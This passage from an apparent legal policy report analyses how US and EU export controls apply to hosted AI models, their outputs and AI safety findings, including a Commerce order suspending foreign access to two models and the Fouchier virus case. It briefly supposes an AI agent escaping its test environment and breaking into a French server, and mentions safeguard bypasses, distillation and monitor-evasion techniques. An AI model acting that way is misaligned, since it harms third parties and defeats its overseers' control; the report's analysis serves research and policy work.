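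Commerce's best answer is that an interim control would be little use if officials had to collect public comments before imposing it. Congress expressly mentioned private notices, which suggests it wanted Commerce to be able to act quickly. A court might therefore let Commerce impose a control first and complete the process later. However, the word "identified" suggests that identification comes first. Even then, an interim control could save time by replacing the rulemaking that would otherwise follow.

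**Military intelligence.** The second ground was 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries, or support their use of military equipment. BIS presumptively denies these license applications.

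The law firm Mayer Brown, in a commentary on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for this concern. But it is strange to restrict a software engineer in Canada under a rule about the military intelligence services of a few countries. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to China would not work, because a Chinese officer can hide his location or use an account that someone else opened in Toronto. That is a reasonable argument about diversion, but it requires a very broad reading of "specific exports", and the Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

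Both grounds also require the model to be something that Commerce can control. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as technology, but never the model itself. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but BIS had adopted that wording by 1996, long before models like these existed. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might rely on the exclusion for published software, but this defence looks weak because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain its weights or code.

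### Whether using a model releases it

A foreign person can deal with a closed-weight model in several ways, and only some of them involve receiving the model. This is how the older rules would probably treat four cases:

| Situation | What the foreign person receives | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a customer's server in Canada | The weights | An export |
| An Indian citizen on Anthropic's staff works directly with the weights in California | The weights | Probably a deemed export |
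| A customer in Canada sends the hosted model a prompt | An answer | Not an export of the model |
| An Indian student in Ohio sends the hosted model a prompt | An answer | Not a release of the model |

Lutnick's order required a license in all four cases. Almost all of Anthropic's foreign users were in the same position as the Canadian customer or the Indian student.

BIS had considered similar questions about cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's computers over the internet. In an opinion on services that store customers' data or run programs on it, the agency advised that renting out computing capacity is outside the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). According to DeButts (2014), the provider also isn't the exporter when a customer uses the service to send a file abroad.

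In 2014 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about an online store whose customers used applications in the cloud without downloading them, which is closer to using a hosted model. Mayer Brown reads the bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as consistently holding that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

The opinions do not fit AI models perfectly. In the 2009 case, the customer supplied the data and the provider only processed it. A language model also contributes information of its own, so the provider may be sending the customer information the customer did not already have. The National Law Review warns that a cloud provider can make a deemed export if its service includes sending technical data to a foreign user. The opinions are therefore good evidence that a user does not receive the model, but they do not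 settle whether its answers are exports.

The 2016 definitions rule supports the same conclusion about the model. A release has to "reveal" technology or source code, and BIS said potential access is not enough. Fable 5's users never saw its weights, architecture or source code, and could not work them out by reading an answer.

The Harvard Law Review bases another argument on the deemed export rule, which excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If giving someone the whole program is not a release, it is hard to see why letting them use a program on another company's server would be. This argument helps the student in Ohio more than the customer in Canada, because sending controlled object code out of the country is still an export.

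The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote that summer. It would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Commerce restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without waiting for the bill to become law.

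If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to argue that using a model releases its technology. But it would still have to decide which models need a license, for which users and on what evidence.

### The government's best replies

Commerce could argue that unlimited use of a model gives a rival much of what it would gain by stealing the weights, because the rival can gradually extract the model's abilities through distillation, by sending it a huge number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. BIS included distillation in the compute calculation for its 2025 control on weights.

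Distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs, is a good reason to worry about some users, but it doesn't show that every user receives the model. The copy has different weights, which come from its maker's own training. A lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract learns nothing useful for building a rival. Distillation would therefore justify limits on suspicious accounts or very large query volumes much better than a ban on all foreign users.

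The government can also argue that the distinction between possessing a model and using it makes little sense for national security. Reddie observes that hosted models give people abroad access to a capability without giving them the technology. A hacker who uses a model to break into a power company does the same harm even if its weights stayed in the United States. That is a strong argument for Congress to regulate access, but the EAR define a deemed export by the release of technology or source code, not by how useful a service is.

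In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice if officials believe a bypass has exposed dangerous capabilities, because they can stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This argument has some force when a model is new and the evidence is incomplete. It would be stronger if the law set a deadline for the government to produce its evidence, as courts require of film censors.

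Commerce might also point to the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services, but those rest on a different statute, which lets the president regulate many kinds of transaction. The Harvard Law Review doubts that Treasury could have issued the June order itself, because the Berman Amendment limits Treasury's powers over informational materials and Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology would not fit well either, since the government designed it for imports from foreign adversaries.

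### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had used Fable 5 to develop its products, and some of its engineers were Canadians working in Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

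Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court had ruled on whether model access is an export or whether Commerce had followed the right procedure.

A future plaintiff would face some of the same obstacles. An order may last only a few weeks, leaving a court little time to decide. Congress has also barred ordinary judicial review of decisions under ECRA, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in the gun-file litigation. A plaintiff would therefore probably have to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside the statute or violated the Constitution.

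Companies have to plan under this uncertainty. When a House member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with voluntary testing, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Answers as controlled technology

Another way to bring AI services under the EAR is to treat an individual answer as the export. If a model generates instructions for making a controlled radar component, the user receives the information in ordinary written form, so this approach doesn't require arguing that using the model releases its weights.

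Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues for applying export controls to model outputs. The definitions of technology in the EAR and technical data in the ITAR depend on what the information is for, and they don't require a human author. A chatbot's answer could therefore need a license if the same information would need one in an engineer's email.

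The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in ITAR classification. The testers asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute kept the categories secret for security reasons, so others cannot check the classifications, and nobody built the equipment to see whether the answers were correct. The tests make it plausible that models can produce controlled information, but they do not show how often this happens or how useful the information is.

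The EAR do not cover published information, so many model answers fall outside them because they repeat what is already on websites or in textbooks. This exclusion is less helpful when a model combines scattered facts into a new design, because nobody has published that design and sending it to one customer does not publish it. A developer would need a way to distinguish an answer that repeats an obscure article from one that goes beyond it.

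The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to "determine and control" sending an item abroad. Just Security argues that this is normally the company that develops and runs a closed-weight model, because it decides who can use the model and which safeguards to apply. A foreign user is the recipient and so cannot also be the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model into answering.

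The cloud opinions somewhat support the opposite view, because BIS did not treat a provider as the exporter of files that its users chose to send. They are most convincing when an American user gets a controlled answer and then emails it to a colleague abroad, because the American is the obvious exporter, but less so when a model sends a new answer directly to someone in Beijing, who had no such file before asking. Neither Commerce nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when the Just Security article appeared.

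Even a developer willing to comply with export controls would find it hard. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Experts can take hours to classify one piece of information, while a model has to answer within seconds and cannot reliably determine a user's location or citizenship.

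This theory supports controls on particular answers better than it supports the order Commerce issued. Rozenshtein suggests that answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might be technology for using controlled hacking tools. But Lutnick's order covered every use of the two models, including requests for recipes and spreadsheets, and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make or use. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Commerce would also have to explain why an answer that a model has not yet written is more than potential access.

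### How an access order affects research

Because the fundamental research exclusion protects results and not inputs, an order on access can stop an experiment without restricting a single paper.

Suppose a university team in Ohio was comparing how well several hosted models resisted misuse when the June order arrived. One member, an Indian citizen on a student visa, could still read the team's data and help write the paper, because the team intended to publish the results. But the order required Anthropic to get a license before letting her send Fable 5 another prompt. Her American colleagues also lost access, because Anthropic had shut the model down for everyone. The team could publish an unfinished comparison, or replace Fable 5 with another model and redo part of the work.

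To stop the same team from publishing, the government would have had to overcome the exclusion for fundamental research, the exclusion for published material and the presumption against prior restraint. Controlling access let it avoid all three. It also kept anyone from producing the result, so the public cannot read or criticise it.

The June order also affected people who test models. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute's British staff use the model again, even to check whether a repair had worked. Anthropic's foreign employees faced the same restriction. Rozenshtein warns that excluding these employees could keep a company from using the researchers it needs to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter dealt with the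 restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks, but not for Fable 5.

Treating a model's answers as technology could affect foreign staff even without an order. Developers often use new models internally before adding all the safeguards, and these models may be more capable than the public versions. If a foreign engineer gets controlled information from one, the company may have made a deemed export. Just Security recommends written control plans, which universities and defence companies already use, to log employees' use of such models and limit who can reach them. Such plans would let a company keep its foreign staff, although it might still have to exclude some of them from the experiments most likely to produce dangerous answers.

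If a company denies a foreign employee access to a model only because the law requires it, and the team remains free to publish, its findings can probably still qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. A funding condition or an outside partner's veto over publication could still disqualify them, as in any other project.

Partial relief also hinders research. From 26 June, the government's list determined which outside organisations could use Mythos 5 without a license. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. It did so at the government's request, and no export order was required. Researchers outside such a group cannot repeat the experiments of those inside it. If officials choose mainly large companies and agencies, independent scientists may have to wait until a model is old before they can check its developer's claims.

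Anthropic also promised to give the government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Advance notice alone does not take research outside the exclusion, because the company remains free to publish.

The damage to research in June was probably small, because the order lasted less than three weeks and covered only two models. The effect on people who find weaknesses could last longer. A researcher who reports a bypass now knows that the government might respond by withdrawing the model. She could then lose access to it and anger the developer she hoped to help. She might still report a serious flaw but hesitate over a minor one whose importance is hard to judge. Lutnick's order restricted Anthropic's models but did not prohibit anyone from publishing what the Amazon researchers had found.

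## Which AI safety findings fall under controls

An AI safety finding can be a percentage, a set of test questions, attack code or a log of what an agent did. Whether a team may share a finding depends mainly on what it would let someone make or use, and on whether the team is publishing it. One evaluation can produce a paper that the team may share anywhere and an appendix that needs a license check.

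### Five questions

Researchers can place most findings by answering these questions in order:

1. Has the government classified the finding, or is it Restricted Data about nuclear weapons?
2. Is it technical data about a military item under the ITAR?
3. Is it technology for an item on the Commerce Control List?
4. Has someone published it, or is it fundamental research that the team intends to publish?
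5. Would sharing it knowingly assist a weapons program or certain foreign military intelligence services?

Export controls can apply differently to a test score, the test questions and the code that ran the test, so a team may have to assess each one separately.

The first step is to check whether a finding is classified, because the EAR's exclusion for published material covers only unclassified information. Restricted Data is the Atomic Energy Act's term for information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the nuclear material in them. Under the government's theory in *The Progressive*, a weapon design that a language model pieced together from public documents could be Restricted Data, even if nobody on the testing team had a security clearance. The Court of Appeals never ruled on that theory, but a team that tests what models know about nuclear weapons can't assume the answers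 are safe to share because they draw on public sources.

The ITAR matter when a finding would help someone design, make or operate a military item, such as a drone's targeting system. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) note that the Munitions List may already cover data relevant to some AI weapons. If the ITAR apply, the team has to use the ITAR's exclusions, which are narrower than the EAR's.

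Most findings have to be checked against the Commerce list. A finding that is not technology needs no further review, and technology that matches no entry is EAR99, which usually needs no license. A team could check the publication exclusions first and reach the same result, but starting with the list shows which controls would apply if the team later decided to keep the finding private.

### Assistance to weapons and military intelligence

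The ban on knowingly helping to make chemical or biological weapons is part of a wider rule limiting what Americans may do, even with information outside the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that ECRA directs the president to control U.S. persons' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services.

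Section 744.6, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, requires a license to "support" chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or nuclear explosives and missiles in certain countries. It also covers military intelligence work for China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries. Support includes moving items that are outside the EAR between or within foreign countries, helping someone else move them, and performing any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the work.

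Export controls can still apply to work that uses only published findings. The part of section 744.6 on Chinese chipmaking excludes published information and fundamental research, but BIS specified that this exclusion does not limit the general prohibitions on weapons and military intelligence. For example, an American safety researcher paid to teach a Chinese military intelligence unit to remove models' safeguards would need a license even if she used only published papers, and BIS would presume against granting it.

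Posting the same papers publicly is different because she would not be working for the unit and probably would not know that it would use them. She could not protect herself by avoiding the facts, however, because the Bureau of Industry and Security infers knowledge from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of them. The clause on moving items mainly covers transfers between foreign countries, although it also mentions sending them "to or from foreign countries in any manner".

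BIS can also notify an individual American that a particular activity needs a license because it could involve such support. If BIS used this power to stop someone from posting a paper publicly, it would face the same First Amendment objections as any other prior restraint. The rule does not apply to activities that already need a license from another agency, such as the Energy Department, which regulates assistance to foreign nuclear programs.

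### The intrusion-software controls

Computer security researchers have already had a long dispute with export regulators over findings that help both attackers and defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, added entries on "intrusion software". According to *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, the EAR definition covers software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections.

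The entries controlled the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, the technology for those systems, and the technology for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself. The control on technology for developing it alarmed researchers, because someone who explains a serious flaw to the engineers fixing it may also have to explain how to write the attack.

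The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a license to export these items to any country except Canada. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a Japanese router might have needed a license to tell the manufacturer how an attack would work. BIS received almost 300 comments. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, many feared that the rule would chill "white hat" research, in which people look for flaws to get them fixed. Others complained that the entries described the wrong items and that legitimate work would need too many licenses.

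American officials decided that they couldn't fix the problem by amending their own proposal, and they renegotiated the entries in 2016 and 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes that the Wassenaar countries published in December 2017:

- The hardware and software entries now referred to "command and control", which aimed them more closely at tools for malicious use.
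- A note excluded technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- Another note excluded products that only provide basic software updates.

BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021. They took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry, and BIS amended them that May.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Examples of suitable recipients in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) include software developers, network administrators, emergency response teams and organisers of bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

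Two separate provisions protect this work. Note 1 to ECCN 4E001 takes the information off the list, whoever the responsible recipient is. License Exception ACE, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets people send controlled tools and other listed cybersecurity items to most destinations. Suppose the Texas researcher has both an explanation of the attack and a controlled tool for delivering it. The rules would probably treat them as follows if she shares them to get a flaw fixed:

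| Recipient responsible for the fix | Explanation of the attack | Controlled delivery tool |
|---|---|---|
| Private company in Germany | Excluded by Note 1 | Allowed under ACE |
| Private company in China | Excluded by Note 1 | Allowed under ACE |
| National response team in Taiwan | Excluded by Note 1 | Allowed under ACE |
| National response team in China | Excluded by Note 1 | License required |

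ACE never applies if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) also reproduces a note that preserves the authorities' right to check that a claimed disclosure is genuine.

### What the repair left open

The revised rule no longer hinders researchers from telling a foreign manufacturer about a flaw. BIS confirmed that a researcher may privately give the manufacturer a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack a system), even if both sides agree never to publish it. Companies also don't have to show BIS their exploits to get a license, because the exploits themselves are not on the Commerce list.

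It did less for researchers who share findings with each other. Commenters told BIS that they often exchange information to prevent future attacks, without having a particular flaw to fix. They asked BIS to exempt routine sharing of exploits, or to extend the definition of fundamental research to transfers of exploit information. BIS declined both requests in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022). It argued that much of what worried them, such as describing attackers' techniques or naming vulnerable products, was never subject to the control.

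That answer is right for general descriptions but doesn't cover unpublished instructions for developing an attack. ACE allows someone to share those instructions with an independent researcher in Germany without a license. Sharing them with an independent researcher in China who has no role in the repair requires a license unless the work qualifies as fundamental research. ACE would also allow sharing them with a Chinese student in an American laboratory, if the student is not acting for a government and the sender has no reason to expect misuse.

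Researchers must also sometimes find out whether a foreign colleague works for a government. One commenter warned that this would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS agreed that exporters would have to make these checks but thought they were necessary to keep the items from certain governments. In its FAQs, BIS gives the example of a security professional invited to train a corporate partner's staff in a country of national security concern. If officials of that country and their technical consultants also attend, releasing controlled items to them requires a license.

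BIS put the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS a better figure. An estimate based on licensing paperwork would leave out the main harm researchers feared, which was that they would avoid conversations that might require a license.

The exclusions cover only ECCN 4E001, which is their most important limit for AI safety. A biologist who reports a model's dangerous answer to its developer can't use Note 1, even though she may have the same purpose as a programmer who reports a flaw. Most people who report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, will not need Note 1, because a prompt written in ordinary English is probably not intrusion software and a description of how it works is probably not technology for developing intrusion software.

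### Six findings

In the earlier example, the safety team at an American AI company had an Indian colleague and planned to publish a paper. Suppose the same team now wants to send six findings to ordinary researchers abroad. All six are unclassified and unrelated to military items.

After public release without restrictions, all six would be outside the EAR under section 734.7. Only the rule on assisting weapons or military intelligence could still matter. The results differ more before publication:

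| Finding | Likely result before publication | Deciding provision | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate dangerous-capability score | No license | Definition of technology | Whether a detailed breakdown reveals a method |
| Biology evaluation with answers | License possible for some answers | Note on results a team decides to restrict, in section 734.8 | Which answers are technology for a listed pathogen |
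| Software flaw found by a model | No license to tell whoever fixes it | Note 1 to ECCN 4E001 | Whether a recipient is responsible for the fix |
| Interpretability method | Usually no license | No matching ECCN | Future controls |
| Training technique for safety and capability | Usually no license, even as a trade secret | No matching ECCN | Future controls, which are more likely here |
| Incident report on an escaped agent | Summary free, attack details depend on recipient | Definition of cyber incident response | How much information is "necessary" |

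### Scores and biology questions

Suppose the team reports that its model answered 70 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. Nobody could use that score to grow a virus. It is not information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so the company could share it with the Indian colleague even without making it public.

A very detailed breakdown of a test score could be treated differently from the score alone. If the team reports which stage of a laboratory process the model helped with, and how, the report may reveal part of the answer to a test question. The government could also treat a score as classified if it supplied classified material for the test.

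The questions and answers need more care because the Commerce list covers technology for developing or producing certain pathogens, as well as the pathogens themselves. Many answers will repeat facts from published textbooks and journal articles, and collecting those facts in a private file does not bring them back under the EAR. Original answers in which experienced virologists explain how to solve practical problems are more difficult. An answer may be controlled technology if it is required to produce a listed pathogen and nobody has published it.

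The team has good reasons to keep those answers private. The answers might help someone do harm, and developers could train future models on them, which would make the test useless. But if the team keeps them private, the fundamental research exclusion would no longer cover them, and section 734.8 makes no exception for secrecy meant to protect the public.

The team could post every unclassified answer online without a license, but it might need a license to send a few of them to a British reviewer who promised to keep them secret. It can still publish the score, the method and the harmless questions, but it would need to do the ordinary license check for each answer it withholds. Specialists could reasonably disagree about how much practical detail an answer needs before it counts as technology.

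Whichever it chose, section 744.6 would still bar U.S. persons on the team from explaining the answers to a known weapons maker.

### Interpretability and training methods

Interpretability methods, which help researchers work out how a model arrives at its answers, are probably EAR99, and so are training techniques, which change how a model behaves. Cremean notes that existing controls on AI software are narrow, so they probably don't cover either one. The team could send both to a colleague in Germany without a license. If it intends to publish them, they are probably also fundamental research.

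The EAR have no category for safety. A training technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would make it refuse more of the requests its developer has told it to refuse, and also finish more of its users' work. Researchers cannot get an exemption by showing that the technique makes models safer, and they do not currently need a license merely because it makes models more capable.

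The company will probably publish the interpretability method but may keep the training technique as a trade secret because of its commercial value. The technique would then lose the fundamental research exclusion, and the Indian colleague could work on it without a license only because it is EAR99. If BIS later added advanced training methods to the Commerce Control List, the company might need a license for him to continue. The published interpretability method would stay outside the EAR unless BIS also changed section 734.7.

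BIS would have a stronger motive to list the training technique than the interpretability method, but it would struggle to write the entry, because a narrow entry would miss the next technique and a broad one would cover much of ordinary machine learning research.

An interpretability paper may also include large extracts from the company's private weights to illustrate its method. The company has to decide separately whether to release those extracts.

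### Software flaws and incident reports

Suppose the company's model finds a vulnerability in a Japanese router and writes an exploit for it. The team has a description of the vulnerability, the exploit, and notes on how the model developed the exploit. BIS says that information about discovering a vulnerability is not controlled and that exploits are generally EAR99, although a military exploit may fall under the ITAR. Only the notes are likely to be technology for developing intrusion software, even though a model wrote the exploit.

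The team can send all three to the manufacturer under the rules for vulnerability disclosure. It can send the notes to a university in Germany under ACE. Sharing with a private researcher in Shanghai who has no part in the repair is harder. If the team intends to publish the notes once the router is safe, the notes may already count as fundamental research, which needs no license.

An agreement with the manufacturer could change that. Manufacturers often ask researchers to wait to publish until a fix is ready, and a team that gives the manufacturer control over the date may have accepted a restriction on publication. Section 734.8 does not mention delays to protect users, so it's uncertain whether a short one would count as a restriction.

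Models can also find flaws faster than people can sort them, so the team might send a file of a hundred flaws to a company that is responsible for fixing only ten. Note 1 covers the attack details for those ten. For the other ninety, the team would need ACE or another exclusion, unless the company is also coordinating the repairs.

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into a company's server in France. In an incident report, the team running the test can freely describe what happened, which systems failed and what the agent appeared to be trying to do. It can also give the French company the full logs, including the attack details, as incident response.

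Other recipients may want the details to prevent a similar incident. A rival laboratory is not responsible for repairing the French server, so sharing with it probably doesn't count as incident response. ACE would usually cover sharing with a rival in Britain or with the British government's AI Security Institute. Sharing controlled details with a Chinese government institute would require a license unless the institute was itself responsible for the response or the details qualified as fundamental research. BIS kept the word "necessary" in the definition of incident response despite commenters' objections, so the team also has to judge how much of the log each responder needs.

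The agent's own actions are a separate matter. According to BIS's FAQs, running security-testing software from an American server is not an export, and the cyber rule does not control the release of an exploit to a foreign computer. But copying a controlled tool onto a foreign network can be an export. BIS wrote these answers for human testers, and it is unclear how BIS would treat an agent that attacks without its developer's instruction. The break-in could still violate computer crime laws.

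### Why a finding can be uncontrolled and dangerous

Export controls are a poor guide to whether a finding is safe to publish. The router exploit is the clearest example. It is probably EAR99, so the team could post it without BIS's permission, and criminals could then use it before the manufacturer had written a fix. BIS left exploits uncontrolled despite such risks because the Wassenaar countries had written the entries to cover delivery tools, and it eased the rules on disclosure because defenders need to share information quickly.

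The EAR's exclusion for published material applies no matter how dangerous the information is. If a team posts a dangerous new laboratory technique, the EAR no longer covers the technique, even though more people can then read it.

Regulators also have to know about a danger before they can list it. A technique for making agents evade monitoring might worry every AI laboratory but not match any ECCN. An evaluator who writes an answer key can add to the danger by putting the facts in a usable order, even if every fact is already public.

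Finally, export controls cover transfers abroad or to foreign persons. An American can give another American an unpublished attack method within the United States without exporting anything, even if the recipient plans to use it against a hospital. Other laws may punish them both, but an export license check would not have revealed the risk.

A safety team therefore has to judge the potential harm separately, by considering what the finding would add to an attacker's abilities, who can fix the problem, and how long they need. The team can usually wait while it decides, because under section 734.8 a voluntary delay does not by itself end the exclusion, as long as the team still intends to publish and is free to do so.

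## Research and publication exemptions outside the United States

An international treaty on AI safety findings would apply to researchers working under different export laws. Most of these laws exempt some research and public information, but several of the exemptions are narrower than the EAR's. In 2012 the Dutch government required a virologist to get an export license before he sent a paper to an American journal.

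### The Wassenaar notes

Each country in the Wassenaar Arrangement applies the group's control lists under its own law. The lists come with a General Technology Note, which limits controls to technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. The note also exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Global Affairs Canada's version of the note is worded almost the same as the European and British versions.

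The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a guide for research organisations, includes the two main definitions. Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts" and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Technology or software is in the public domain if it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction.

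The American exclusion can cover applied research because it depends on whether researchers are free to publish and intend to, while the Wassenaar definition of basic research depends on the purpose of the work. A team trying to stop a language model from deceiving its users has a practical aim, so its work may not count as basic research even if it publishes everything. A team studying how a model stores facts is more likely to qualify. The Wassenaar definition does not mention publication, so a company could keep basic research secret without losing the exemption, which it could not do under the EAR.

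The public-domain exemption covers only information that someone has already made available. The Wassenaar definition has no equivalent of the EAR's provision for submitted manuscripts. If a new result is controlled technology and is not basic research, its author may therefore need a license to send it to a foreign editor.

The basic-research exemption also covers only technology, not software. According to a copy of the EU list on the legal website Lexploria, a separate note exempts software that is generally available to the public, for example because shops sell it from stock. A researcher can't claim an exemption for unpublished code that matches an entry on the list just because the code is part of a basic research project.

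These limits matter only if the list covers the technology in the first place.

### The European Union

Regulation 2021/821 applies in every EU member state, but national authorities issue the licenses. Its Annex I combines the Wassenaar list with lists from other international groups that cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. The EU updated the annex in November 2025 to reflect the Wassenaar list of December 2024. The European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no change to the general notes, so the three exemptions remain. However, the separate note on nuclear technology in the European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) omits the patent application exemption.

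Applied research has no exemption of its own. According to the Commission's guide, much research is still free of controls, either because it is unrelated to any listed item or because it does not concern the features that put the item on the list. The guide is not binding, and researchers remain responsible for correctly determining whether their work is controlled.

In EU law, exporting technology includes sending it electronically outside the EU or making it available electronically to people outside the EU. Posting a controlled method on a website can therefore count as an export. Explaining the method to a Chinese student in a Rotterdam laboratory generally does not, because the EU has no equivalent of the American deemed export rule. Separate rules on technical assistance may still apply.

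Annex I does not list the weights of general-purpose AI models or ordinary methods of training them, but it does include the Wassenaar controls on systems for delivering intrusion software. Governments can also require licenses for some unlisted items, mainly because of how the recipient might use them, and can adopt national controls for public security or human rights reasons. Most European AI safety researchers can publish without an export license, more because Annex I does not list their work than because of the research exemption.

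Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publishing a model can end the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research. The exemption covers models developed and put into service solely for research. Uploading one to a public repository may count as placing it on the market, even if it is free, and the researchers could then have to meet many of the same documentation and safety requirements as a company. Their argument concerns published models and demonstrations, and even if it is correct, no one would need a license to publish a paper.

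### The Fouchier case

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, was studying whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the work. His team genetically altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Virologists use ferrets because their respiratory systems resemble those of humans. Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and prepared a paper for the American journal *Science*.

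*Science* referred the manuscript to the NIH, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, according to *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017). In December the board unanimously recommended against publishing it unless the authors removed some details of their methods. It gave similar advice about a paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo.

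This advice caused an export control problem before anyone had refused a license. While publication was on hold, American and Dutch controls limited who could see the drafts. When the board met to reconsider, the foreign experts needed special licenses from both governments and could read only paper copies, which they had to return, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). The American restrictions followed from the publication test, as *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a study of a later virus experiment, explains.

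In March 2012 the board recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. American opposition had largely ended, but the Dutch government then insisted on an export license.

Dutch ministers explained their position to parliament in a letter of 19 April, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Highly pathogenic H5 viruses were on the control list of Regulation 428/2009, the predecessor of the current EU regulation, and the ministers concluded that the controls also covered detailed information about developing or producing listed pathogens. They said Fouchier needed a license before offering his manuscript to *Science* because it contained such information. They said the same about a third manuscript, which he had written with Kawaoka and a British researcher.

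Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no other legal means of doing so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

Fouchier replied that his work was basic science and therefore exempt. He objected that applying for a license would set a precedent, and he considered submitting the paper without permission, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). Exporting it without a license could have led to up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest on 24 April, a day after the government discussed the risks with foreign officials, scientists and journal editors.

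The government granted the license on 27 April. The responsible minister told parliament that he had taken account of the American board's favorable advice and the American government's decision to follow it (Dutch government). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

Erasmus Medical Center still wanted a court to decide whether he had needed a license. On 20 September 2013, the District Court of Noord-Holland in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that preventing the spread of weapons was the regulation's priority and that judges should therefore read the exemptions narrowly.

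Fouchier's lawyer argued first that the methods were already in the public domain because other scientists had described them. The court disagreed because Fouchier had selected and described the particular genetic changes that let the virus spread between mammals, and *Science*'s interest in publishing the paper suggested that this was new.

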